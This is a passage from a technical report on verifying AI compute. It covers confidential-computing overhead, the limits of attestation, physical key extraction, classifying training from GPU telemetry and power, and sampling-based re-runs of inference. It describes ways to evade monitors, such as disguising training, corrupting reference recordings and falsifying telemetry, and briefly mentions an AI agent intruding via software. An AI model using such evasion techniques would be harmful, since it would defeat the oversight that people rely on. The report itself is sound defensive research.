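NVIDIA has published measurements of how much confidential computing slows a B300 server running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. When prompts and answers were each about 1,000 tokens long, the protection reduced the number of tokens per second by between 2.0% and 7.5%, depending on how many requests the server handled at once. The average over seven settings was 4.9%. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 3.6% and averaged 2.8%. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings reached that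 figure.

NVIDIA attributes much of the loss to the overhead of encrypting each piece of work that the processor hands to the GPU. Splitting a job into smaller pieces adds this overhead more often. In a datacentre with 10,000 chips, losing 5% of output is like losing 500 chips, the same number as in the earlier example of diverted compute. A developer might accept this loss to protect its most valuable models, but it is a lot to lose on every job.

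The test also covered only inference on a single server, using software that engineers had adapted to reduce the overhead. Training involves much more traffic between servers, so its overhead could be quite different.

### What an attestation proves in four cases

Suppose a developer approves a training program and attests every server before releasing the training data to it. If somebody alters the program, its hash changes, the register holds a different value, and the server never gets the data. The modified package in the OpenAI incident would have failed such a check, provided the machine loading it measured its packages.

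That condition is hard to meet. Gloria Z thinks attestation is perhaps most likely to fail because of gaps in what the machine measures, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits. Startup options and other settings can change what a program does without changing its file, so the measurements have to include them.

Attestation is also weaker after startup. If an intruder takes over the operating system an hour later, the report from startup is still genuine but no longer describes the machine. A verifier can ask for a new report, but this helps only if the intruder's changes affect something the machine measures. Companies that sell private AI services try to reduce this risk by removing tools an intruder could use, such as remote login and software installers.

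Attestation still passes when an unchanged program is fed altered data, because the program's hash doesn't depend on the data it reads. The poisoned documents in the experiment described earlier would not have changed the hash.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes to extend the evidence to cover the data. The system starts with a small attested program called a controller. The controller creates a signing key and includes the public half in its own attestation, so that anyone can tell which program holds the key. It then starts and attests a confidential virtual machine and sends it the code and data. After the job, the virtual machine returns hashes of the code, inputs and outputs, and the controller signs a certificate containing them. A buyer or regulator can check this certificate long after the machine has shut down, without seeing the data.

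Such a certificate, like a commitment to the training data, would reveal poisoning after the dataset was approved, but not poisoned documents that were already in it. The design also assumes that the data's owner and the company running the service do not collude.

**A backdoor in the approved program.** The attestation passes here too, and correctly, because the approved program did load. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to a real review, such as an audit. Auditors normally read source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, so a verifier also needs to know that the two correspond. The best way to check is to recompile the source and see whether the hash matches.

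CENSUS reproduced the Intel program that signs reports, but could not reproduce the module that isolates Intel's confidential virtual machines because there were no tools for doing so. Google had also not released the source code of the firmware that starts its virtual machines. As of April 2025, customers therefore had to take two of the most sensitive pieces of software largely on trust.

Attestation becomes more useful once someone discovers a backdoor in approved software. The verifier can remove the bad version from the approved list, and the signed reports, if the developer has kept them, show which machines loaded it. A public log of approved software also makes it harder for an operator to use a special version on one machine and later deny it.

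An attestation describes only the machine that produced it. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run one virtual machine that passes every check and a second, unattested one that runs a different model or skips the monitoring. The first can't reveal the second because the hardware isolates them from each other.

NVIDIA's rules make this harder on a single server, because each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine at a time, so while eight GPUs are assigned to an attested virtual machine, no other virtual machine can use them. But the operator may have another server, or may restart the same server between checks. Gloria Z considers a datacentre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, in which 1% of the capacity goes to undeclared work. At full speed, that 1% would perform 10²⁴ operations in 116 days. At the more realistic 40% utilisation used earlier, it would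 take about 290 days. Ruling out such undeclared work requires compute accounting as well as attestations.

### Physical attacks and the makers' keys

All four cases assume that only the chip can use its signing key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers showed that this assumption could fail by extracting attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older protected-computing technology. The attacks also affect TDX, the newer technology that Intel's confidential virtual machines rely on. Someone with a stolen key could sign false reports. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of attacks in this class at under $1,000.

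Intel and AMD have said in security advisories that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. NVIDIA set a similar limit in August 2025, when Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats its confidential mode covers and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it doesn't. These limits are reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the datacentre's physical security, but they are a serious problem for a regulator, because a company or state that owns its datacentre has unrestricted physical access to the servers.

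A maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate only after it learns of the theft. The makers are also a risk. CENSUS found that Intel is technically able to sign an altered report so that it would still pass, though the testers consider this unlikely. Gloria Z regards this dependence on a few companies' keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept. A state may be unwilling to rely on attestations if the chip maker is based in a rival state.

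Some attacks on confidential computing need no physical access. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for a malicious hypervisor to learn secrets from a protected virtual machine. Chip makers can often fix these flaws with updates, so a verifier has to keep its list of acceptable firmware versions current.

### What runs and where it runs

Since physical access can defeat attestation, a verifier has good reason to ask where the machine is. An ordinary attestation doesn't show this. A server in a guarded datacentre and an identical one in a private workshop can both produce valid reports. The signal-delay checks discussed earlier are too coarse to tell one building from another.

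Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a system that links a processor's attestation, which shows what is running, to evidence of whose datacentre the processor is in. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores and signs measurements. In DCEA, the cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers, in effect promising that the server is in its datacentre. The difficulty is proving that the attestation and the TPM evidence come from the same server, because an operator could otherwise combine genuine evidence from two different ones.

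In the strongest version, where the tenant has the whole server, this works as follows:

1. As the server starts, it measures its own software, including the hypervisor, into the TPM.
2. A program on the server creates a new signing key that works only while the TPM holds the approved measurements. The TPM signs a statement that vouches for this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the new public key into its own report, which then gets a signature under Intel's certificates.
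4. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back one report signed with the new key and one from the processor. It checks both chains of certificates, confirms that the hash belongs to the new key, and compares the measurements that appear in both reports.

Any two servers with the same software have the same measurements, so matching measurements alone wouldn't show which server is running the confidential virtual machine. The TPM's certificate identifies the server, and the hash ties the confidential virtual machine to that server.

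Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this binding holds even if an attacker controls all of the server's ordinary software. They also built a prototype on Google Cloud. A complete check takes about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary cloud machine. On a dedicated server, the steps add up to just under two seconds, though some can run at the same time. The check is therefore quick enough to repeat regularly. The prototype covers Intel processors; AMD's lack the registers that the comparison requires. It does not cover GPUs, so a verifier of AI work would still have to tie each GPU to the virtual machine.

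The TPM's certificates can reveal which region a machine is in. A tenant who wants to keep this private can have the virtual machine compare the evidence itself and report only whether it matches.

DCEA is weaker when the cloud company runs the server's software, as it does for most customers. The company then controls both the certificates and a software version of the TPM, and the customer has to trust it to manage them honestly. Even the strongest version of DCEA assumes that the company won't physically attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues think this is a safe assumption, since the company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack.

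That argument works for a customer who rents from a large cloud provider, but it fails if the datacentre belongs to the developer or state under investigation, because they would be issuing the certificates. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could instead certify the hardware and use tamper-evident enclosures to protect it.

A developer's security team can trust a valid attestation much more than a regulator can, at least in the company's own datacentre, because an outside hacker or an AI agent that gets in through software can't take a server apart. An employee with access to the racks could still carry out a physical attack, and the team has to rely on locks, cameras and colleagues to prevent that.

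## Identifying workloads from telemetry and power

An attestation can show which software a machine loaded, but a verifier may also want to know what the chips did afterwards. Workload classification means inferring this from measurements such as power or temperature, without looking at the operator's data or code. The main goal is usually to tell training from inference, because many proposed rules restrict only training. Five studies from 2026 tested different methods for this or a closely related task. Several found training easy to recognise on a single chip, but none took measurements in a working AI datacentre.

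### Why training looks different

A chip training a model repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The two passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The update involves little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so the chip briefly draws less current. A fast enough recording of the current shows a dip at every update.

Inference has no backward pass or update, and its two phases look quite different. During prefill, when the model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and works about as hard as in training, so this phase is easy to confuse with training. During decode, when the model generates a reply, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 deliberately difficult inference set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them, the balance between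 arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Averages can mislead, so a verifier needs to see how the chip's activity changes over time.

Most large training runs also produce a slower power cycle across the cluster, because thousands of GPUs compute in step and then wait while they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), by Ko and Zhu, models this as a cycle of high power during computing and low power during communication. The cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by roughly 30% during communication. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them.

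Measurements from real hardware support this. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power of eight servers rising and falling together in a square wave as they trained a model with 70 billion weights. The drops can be much deeper than 30%. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth them out, large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. The swings are also visible from the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, that contained an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second. The oscillation came from AI training, though it looked at first like a stability problem.

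Power readings lose some detail between the chip and the grid. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change, so a whole site takes around 50 milliseconds to ramp up or down. A meter at the site's entrance therefore misses fast changes that a probe on one chip can record, but it can easily detect a pattern that repeats once a second.

### Readings from the chip itself

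Rahman and Tajdari used only the telemetry that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. They collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use, and data going in and out, during 1,404 runs totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs covered nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to label each stretch of readings as training or not.

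The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. That figure includes disguised work, although Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline without any. The windows came from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and 421 of the 1,404 were disguised training. The work was also fairly familiar, because the classifier was tested on new runs but could have learned from other runs of the same workload. On new runs of undisguised work, it made no mistakes when its training data included the same model of GPU. When its training data left out a whole type of ordinary work, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

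These results carried over well to different hardware. After being trained on data from eight GPU models, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. But no run used more than eight GPUs, and the inference runs did not include a busy service with many users, which is what a large developer's inference chips mostly run.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that stays useful even if the operator controls both the server and the GPU's firmware. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with something else.

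One of their puzzles is a lottery in which the chip tries random inputs until one has a hash below a target value. On a T4, a small older GPU, this took an average of 19 seconds when the chip was otherwise idle and 52 seconds when it was also running a model with 7 billion weights. But the measured times followed an exponential distribution, which varies so widely that the verifier would have to send many puzzles. If it treated any answer slower than 30 seconds as a sign of other work, a single puzzle would wrongly flag an idle chip 21% of the time and miss a busy one 44% of the time.

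A second puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The time it takes hardly depends on chance, and repeated runs on an idle T4 differed by only hundredths of a second. Running a language model at the same time raised the average from 5.1 seconds to between 6.0 and 9.3 seconds. The biggest of the three models caused the smallest delay, so the delay shows that the chip is busy but not how big the other job is.

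Monfared and colleagues also tested a memory check. They filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asked for a calculation that used the data. If the operator had moved the data out to make room for a model, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer. The check hardly slows other work, but it ties up most of the chip's memory. The puzzles that run continuously, by contrast, use power and slow legitimate jobs.

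None of these tests can distinguish training from inference. The competing work in the experiments was always inference, and the paper gives no alarm thresholds or error rates. The tests seem most useful for confirming hours reported as idle in a compute account, because a quick, correct answer from a chip is evidence that nothing else was using it at that moment.

### A probe on the power cable

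A verifier can also measure a GPU from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the coil's output about 10 million times a second. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, so it needs no electrical connection and doesn't rely on the operator's software.

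The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times running inference and ten times running each of three kinds of training. The other 250 were of work unrelated to AI or of the idle chip. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training.

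Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz. Sampling at a much lower rate, about 38,000 samples a second, reduced accuracy only slightly, to 94.6%, so a practical sensor could be much simpler than the laboratory one.

However, the experiment's inference recordings contained only prefill, so the classifier was never tested on a chip generating a reply. Kimpson later tried classifiers built from the same published data on recordings of a different model. One version labelled every window of legitimate prefill as training. Another mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of three hidden training runs entirely. The two studies filtered and sampled the current differently, which may explain some of these errors, but a verifier can't assume that a classifier will work as well in a new setting.

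Kimpson's own study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compares a chip's activity with its declared work instead of trying to recognise training. The operator declares what the chip will run, and the verifier records the chip's current while it does that work. A monitor later raises an alarm if the current stops resembling the recordings, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work.

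Kimpson hid training episodes lasting between five seconds and four minutes in a day of declared inference. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, and the declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all with a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor scores each five-second window by how unusual it looks, and raises an alarm when the scores of three out of five successive windows exceed a threshold. It detected all 188 episodes that counted in the test. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

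An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. A regulator enforcing a limit on training would therefore have to investigate further, but this is an advantage for a security team, which would want to know about any undeclared job.

The margin was thin, though. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71, with the threshold at 0.63. Kimpson did not test a datacentre that serves dozens of models. Such a datacentre would have many more kinds of normal behaviour, and some of them might score as high as undeclared work.

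### One meter for a whole site

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that verifiers will more often have to rely on a meter on a rack or on the site's power supply. They ask whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run.

The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step of training waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone whose pitch changes:

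1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly each rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the rest.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest rhythms, with a penalty each time it jumps to a different one.
4. Report training if the path's average score is higher than 99% of the scores from a site whose main job is inference.

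No facility-level recordings were available, so the test used simulated power, with the training part based on Ko and Zhu's model. The method detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted wildly. The detection rate of a simpler test that looks for one fixed rhythm fell from 98% to 23% with moderate drift. The meter doesn't have to be sophisticated, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would average out the rhythm.

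The main reason for caution is the simulation, because Kimpson and colleagues devised its inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements. The meter can also detect a regular cycle but not its cause. Large batches of inference can produce such a cycle, and so can a GPU's own power management, which on one A100 produced 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. The 0.4 cycles per second in Dominion's grid data is in the same range. Batteries or other equipment that smooth a site's power for the grid would also weaken the signal, and the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

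A site meter is also better suited to a regulator than to a security team. In the main simulations, one job used 90% of the power for computing, and four small training runs shared another 5% as part of the normal background. The 500 diverted chips in the earlier example, out of a site's 10,000, would use about as much power as those four runs combined. The method still found a training run that used a fifth of the power, but that was the smallest share tested and would be about 2,000 chips.

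Adding up the electricity over a month doesn't solve this problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out. The energy per operation varies with the numbers a chip multiplies, the precision it uses and its clock speed, so the verifier can predict the energy of the declared work only within a range. Roughly:

largest hidden work = (range of energy for declared work + range for overhead) ÷ (least energy per hidden operation)

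Suppose the declared work could legitimately need anything from 1,000 to 1,200 units of energy, the overhead is known exactly, and a hidden operation needs at least 10 units. If the meter reads 1,200, the declared work may have used only 1,000, leaving enough energy for up to 20 hidden operations. For A100 GPUs, the paper puts the worst case for hidden computation at 116% of the chips' maximum output in the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because chips can perform more operations in simpler formats. If the verifier can take further steps, such as re-running the declared work to measure its energy, the worst case falls to 5.9%, which is equivalent to the output of 590 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

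### Training that someone tries to hide

Four of the studies also tested disguised training. Some disguises made training considerably harder to detect, but the cost to the operator, where measured, was usually high. The table gives results for the most effective disguises in each study, except that the costs in the second row cover all four disguises tested.

| Study | Disguised training detected | Cost to the operator |
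| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43–87%, when the disguise was new to the classifier | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88% of recordings, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | At least 99.9% of windows | Not measured |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated power) | 87% of runs within a day | 93% more compute |

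The first row is from a severe test, in which the people disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Average accuracy across all 20 families of disguise, each new to the classifier when tested, was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the families that exploited knowledge of the earlier version. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as the result of this test.

Kimpson's 99.9% result is less impressive than it looks, because nobody adapted the disguises to that monitor and the test left out the disguise that had worked best against the other two classifiers.

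A loss of 28–69% in speed would stretch a 30-day training run to between 42 and 98 days, giving a verifier more time to notice it. An operator who needs 93% more compute also has nearly twice as many chip-hours to explain in a compute account, so classification and accounting can reinforce each other. But the 93% figure comes from training a model of 30 million weights on one A100, and the overhead could be quite different for a frontier model.

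### False alarms on 10,000 chips

If each chip produces one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour, or 27,000 a day, which is more than any security team could investigate.

The true false-alarm rate could be much lower or much higher, because the test included very little real work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the false alarm occurred during that time. There were no false alarms in the other 0.475 hours, when the chip was generating text, but that period is so short that the 95% confidence range runs from zero to 6.3 an hour. Across 10,000 busy chips, that is between zero and 63,000 false alarms an hour.

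If a team is willing to investigate one false alarm a day, each of its 10,000 chips can raise only one about every 27 years. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 chip-days of known work without a false alarm, for example a month on 1,000 chips. None of the published tests comes close to this.

The telemetry-based classifier has the same problem. It wrongly labelled 3.06% of 30-second windows as training. If 10,000 chips were running only inference and the verifier acted on every window, it would get about 37,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more training.

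A regulator can do better by looking for many alarms at once. Suppose false alarms on 10,000 chips arrive independently at a total rate of 1,100 an hour and last ten seconds each. Only about three chips would be in false alarm at any moment, so a training run that set off alarms on 1,000 chips would be unmistakable. A security team would find it harder to distinguish a job on five chips from false alarms, although it could ignore alarms that stop within a minute. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a software update that slightly changed how every chip runs could set off thousands of alarms together.

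A site meter produces far fewer false alarms because each site has only one. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, it would give about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this further by combining evidence from successive windows. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, their combined test raised three false alarms. A real site could have more, since the calculation assumes that errors in different windows are unrelated, but a background job that looks like training might run for weeks.

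Even a real alarm would only start an investigation, because the operator may have changed the workload by mistake or for a good reason. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must follow up but which doesn't establish a violation.

### Telemetry or an independent sensor

Telemetry is cheaper than a current probe, because every recent NVIDIA GPU already provides it. Collecting it doesn't slow the chip down, and it includes several kinds of reading, where a probe provides only one. It may be good enough for a cloud provider monitoring a customer, as long as the provider controls the software that collects the readings.

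When the operator is the suspect, its software could replace the readings with invented ones or with ones recorded during permitted work, and no classifier, however accurate, can correct for this. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a verifier would need a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring program, signed readings, and attestation of the program. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the tamper-resistant paths and attested monitoring firmware this requires do not yet exist. Commercial services such as Fleet Intelligence, described earlier, don't provide them.

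The verifier's own probe or meter does not rely on the operator's software, but the verifier must install it, protect it from interference, and make sure it measures all the electricity used. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

Operators may object to a very fast probe because it could reveal details of their models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical emissions from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. An agreement could limit how often the verifier takes readings. A site meter needs only two readings a second, so it should reveal much less about a model than a probe that takes millions.

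Combining telemetry with a power meter may be the most practical approach. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug across 49 workloads. During normal work, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, and the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. In some disguised runs, the rest of the computer used 180–230 watts, which the GPU's telemetry didn't show. In a datacentre, a meter on each rack could provide the same kind of check. If eight 700-watt GPUs reported being idle while running at full power, several kilowatts would be missing from the telemetry.

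A developer monitoring its own cluster also has reason to collect both telemetry and power readings, because an intruder who takes over its servers can alter the telemetry but not the readings from a power meter that sends its data over a separate network.

### When the reference recording is wrong

A monitor that learns what is normal from recordings depends on those recordings being complete and unfalsified. Kimpson's monitor uses two sets of recordings, both of declared work. It learns what declared work looks like from the first set, then scores the second and sets the threshold so that only the most unusual 5% of windows in that set exceed it.

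If a type of declared work is missing from both sets, the failure is obvious to anyone using the monitor. When Kimpson removed idling from both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Kimpson then left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second. Idle windows now scored as very unusual, and because they were supposed to be normal, the threshold rose from 0.63 to 0.79. All hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared inference, which made it seem from the outside to be working perfectly.

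Unauthorised training during the recording has a similar effect. In the first set, it makes the monitor treat training as normal, and in the second, it raises the threshold until other training can pass. Kimpson found that even a small share of training in the recordings could be enough. False alarms did not increase in either case, so an absence of alarms is not evidence that nothing is wrong.

An outside verifier can deal with this by supervising the recording and treating the operator as a suspect from the start. A developer monitoring its own cluster might be less careful, because it trusts itself. It might record the cluster for a few weeks and treat that activity as normal. If someone had already diverted 500 chips when the recording began, their work would become part of the reference, and the monitor might never report it.

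The developer should therefore make the recordings on machines it has just rebuilt, with attested software, no outside connections and only approved jobs. A timing test like the one Monfared and colleagues propose could help confirm that a supposedly idle chip was idle. The recordings also need to cover several days, because Kimpson found in a rough check that a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

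The team should then test the monitor by running jobs that it ought to catch. In such a test, Kimpson's working monitor flagged all ordinary training and the one with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. But some of the test jobs have to closely resemble declared work. When the second set contained a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but completely missed a hidden run.

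The hardest part for a developer may be keeping the reference up to date. Research clusters like the two in Shanghai run thousands of jobs a day, and each new kind of work would need its own recording or would set off alarms. Approved training is routine on these clusters, so a classifier that only recognises training would keep flagging legitimate jobs. Monitoring would be easier to start on chips that do one thing for months, such as those that serve a finished model to the public. Even there, an intruder who used the same model to answer their own requests would probably produce a current that looked normal.

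## Recording workloads and re-running samples

An intruder using an approved model may leave a normal power trace, but the requests and replies still have to cross a network. A verifier with a trustworthy record of that traffic could later check what users asked the model and whether the replies came from it. The record covers the content of the work, while power readings reveal at most the type of work. It also contains the prover's most sensitive data, so much of the design effort goes into letting a verifier check the record without reading it.

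### From a network cable to an agreed answer

Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder for this purpose, and Cankaya's later system overview adds what happens to the records afterwards. Both proposals have rival states in mind, and both assume that guards and sensors close off every other way for data to leave the datacentre. A single user's question would pass through the system like this:

1. The question arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the datacentre decrypts it. The recorder sits just behind the gateway, where it sees the plain traffic in both directions.
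2. The recorder hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without knowing which packets belong to which question.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together, gives one copy to the verifier and one to the prover.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the recorder sent out nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each job.
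5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a closed evaluation environment inside the prover's datacentre.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the work. Computers in the closed environment check the traffic against the hashes, then run the question through the declared model again.
7. If the reply matches, software checks the job against the agreed rules, for example that the model was on an approved list. The computers compare verdicts, and only an answer they agree on leaves the environment.

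When nothing is wrong, that answer might contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. The verifier never receives the question, the reply or the model.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If the prover can't produce data that fits the hash, the prover has failed the check. If the data fits but the re-run gives a different reply, the prover may have lied about the job or its settings, or there may be a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the evaluating computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the environment and the disagreement needs explaining. The two sides would have to settle in advance how to investigate. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or a run of harmless bugs could wreck the agreement.

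The prover also has to store a lot of data. At about 200 bytes of packaging per token, a site that produces a million tokens a second would generate about 17 terabytes a day, or about 6 petabytes a year. Storing this is a real but small expense for a datacentre of that size.

The system suits inference much better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a large model by itself, so a recorder on the group's outside link captures all the prompts and replies without having to record the heavy traffic between chips. A training run may occupy a whole cluster, so the recorders would have to cover all the cluster's outside links or tap its internal networks. Those networks carry so much data that Cankaya expects a verifier could record only random samples of it.

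Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The system overview sets a goal of adding less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the monitored hardware. The equipment still needs to be built and tested against attack.

### Who has to trust what

No processor in this design needs the trust of both sides, because each side can check the output of any device it distrusts:

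| Device | Side that relies on it | How the other side checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical splitter | Both | Either side can examine it under a microscope |
| Recorder that computes the hashes | Verifier | The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recomputes them |
| Gateway that forwards the hashes | Prover | The verifier receives a copy of the forwarded signal and compares it with what the recorder sent |
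| Evaluation computers | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves unless the computers agree |

A dishonest recorder could send correct hashes and still hide a message in the exact timing or shape of the light pulses. To prevent this, the forwarding gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the prover chooses.

Some fields in a network packet, such as the starting number of a connection, must be unpredictable for security. Whoever picks these numbers could use them to pass messages, so Cankaya and colleagues have the prover and verifier generate them together, using a protocol that works like a joint coin toss. The recorder then overwrites the original values.

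The evaluation environment is harder to secure, since re-running a large model takes powerful chips, and neither side can be sure what is inside them. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control the powerful one. The small computer passes on the question but holds back the reply the prover claims to have sent. Even a compromised GPU can't copy a reply it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation. At least three such pairs would run in parallel, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with parts from different suppliers.

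The verifier's computer could still leak one bit of information to the verifier by disagreeing on purpose, which would result in silence. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. Leaks matter more here than elsewhere in the datacentre, because the verifier's own machines are handling the prover's weights and customer data. The environment might fill only three racks, though, which would be much easier to guard than a whole datacentre.

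A developer checking its own cluster can skip most of this, since its security team may already have access to the weights and the traffic. It doesn't need splitters or a third party, but it does need a recorder that an intruder can't alter and a clean machine for the re-runs.

### What random checks can establish

If a fraction f of the records are false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − f. All n chosen records are genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

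chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% false records and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of false records | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 25.9% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. This is why re-running samples can be practical even for a huge datacentre. Sampling also favours the verifier when a government that has signed a treaty is trying to cheat undetected, because finding one false record is enough to expose it.

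The formula assumes that the prover can't predict which records the verifier will choose, which is why the hashes have to come before the choice. It also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check catches a false record only half the time, the 95% in the first row falls to about 78%.

Random checks are poor at finding rare events. If an intruder has altered one record in a million, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. That may be acceptable to a regulator looking for months of forbidden work. A security team worried about one act of sabotage should deliberately re-run the most sensitive jobs and check the rest at random. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies a related approach for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. It ranks stretches of a run by the model's recorded error and by how much its weights changed, and examines how the rankings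 affect the resources an audit needs.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme that divides a single inference job into chunks and checks some of them, defines a false chunk as one whose output doesn't follow from its input. A false chunk needn't correspond to a skipped layer or to any particular saving in compute, so a verifier who is 95% sure that fewer than 1% of chunks are false can't conclude that the prover hid less than 1% of its compute.

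The most serious limit is that f counts false records, and work that nobody recorded isn't among them. Suppose a datacentre has 10,000 chips, and 9,500 of them do declared work with perfectly honest records while the other 500 train a secret model. Every record is genuine, so f is zero and the formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

No number of checks would reveal the 500 chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore treats ruling out hidden compute as a separate job for the auditor, which requires accounting for all chip time.

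The recorders do make hidden work less useful, because its results have to be sent out secretly. Cankaya thinks defences against channels such as radio and power-line signals could limit secret transmissions to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a one-page secret, such as a better training recipe, could be sent within about a minute.

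### Why the same job gives different numbers

Step 7 assumes that a re-run reproduces the original reply. It often doesn't on ordinary AI systems, even when everybody is honest, because computers round their results.

On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. If the machine adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

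A GPU adds up thousands of products for each value it computes. The order of addition depends on the chip model, the software, the number of chips sharing the work, and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Changing the order usually makes only a tiny difference to the result. But occasionally two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. After that, the replies from two runs may have little in common.

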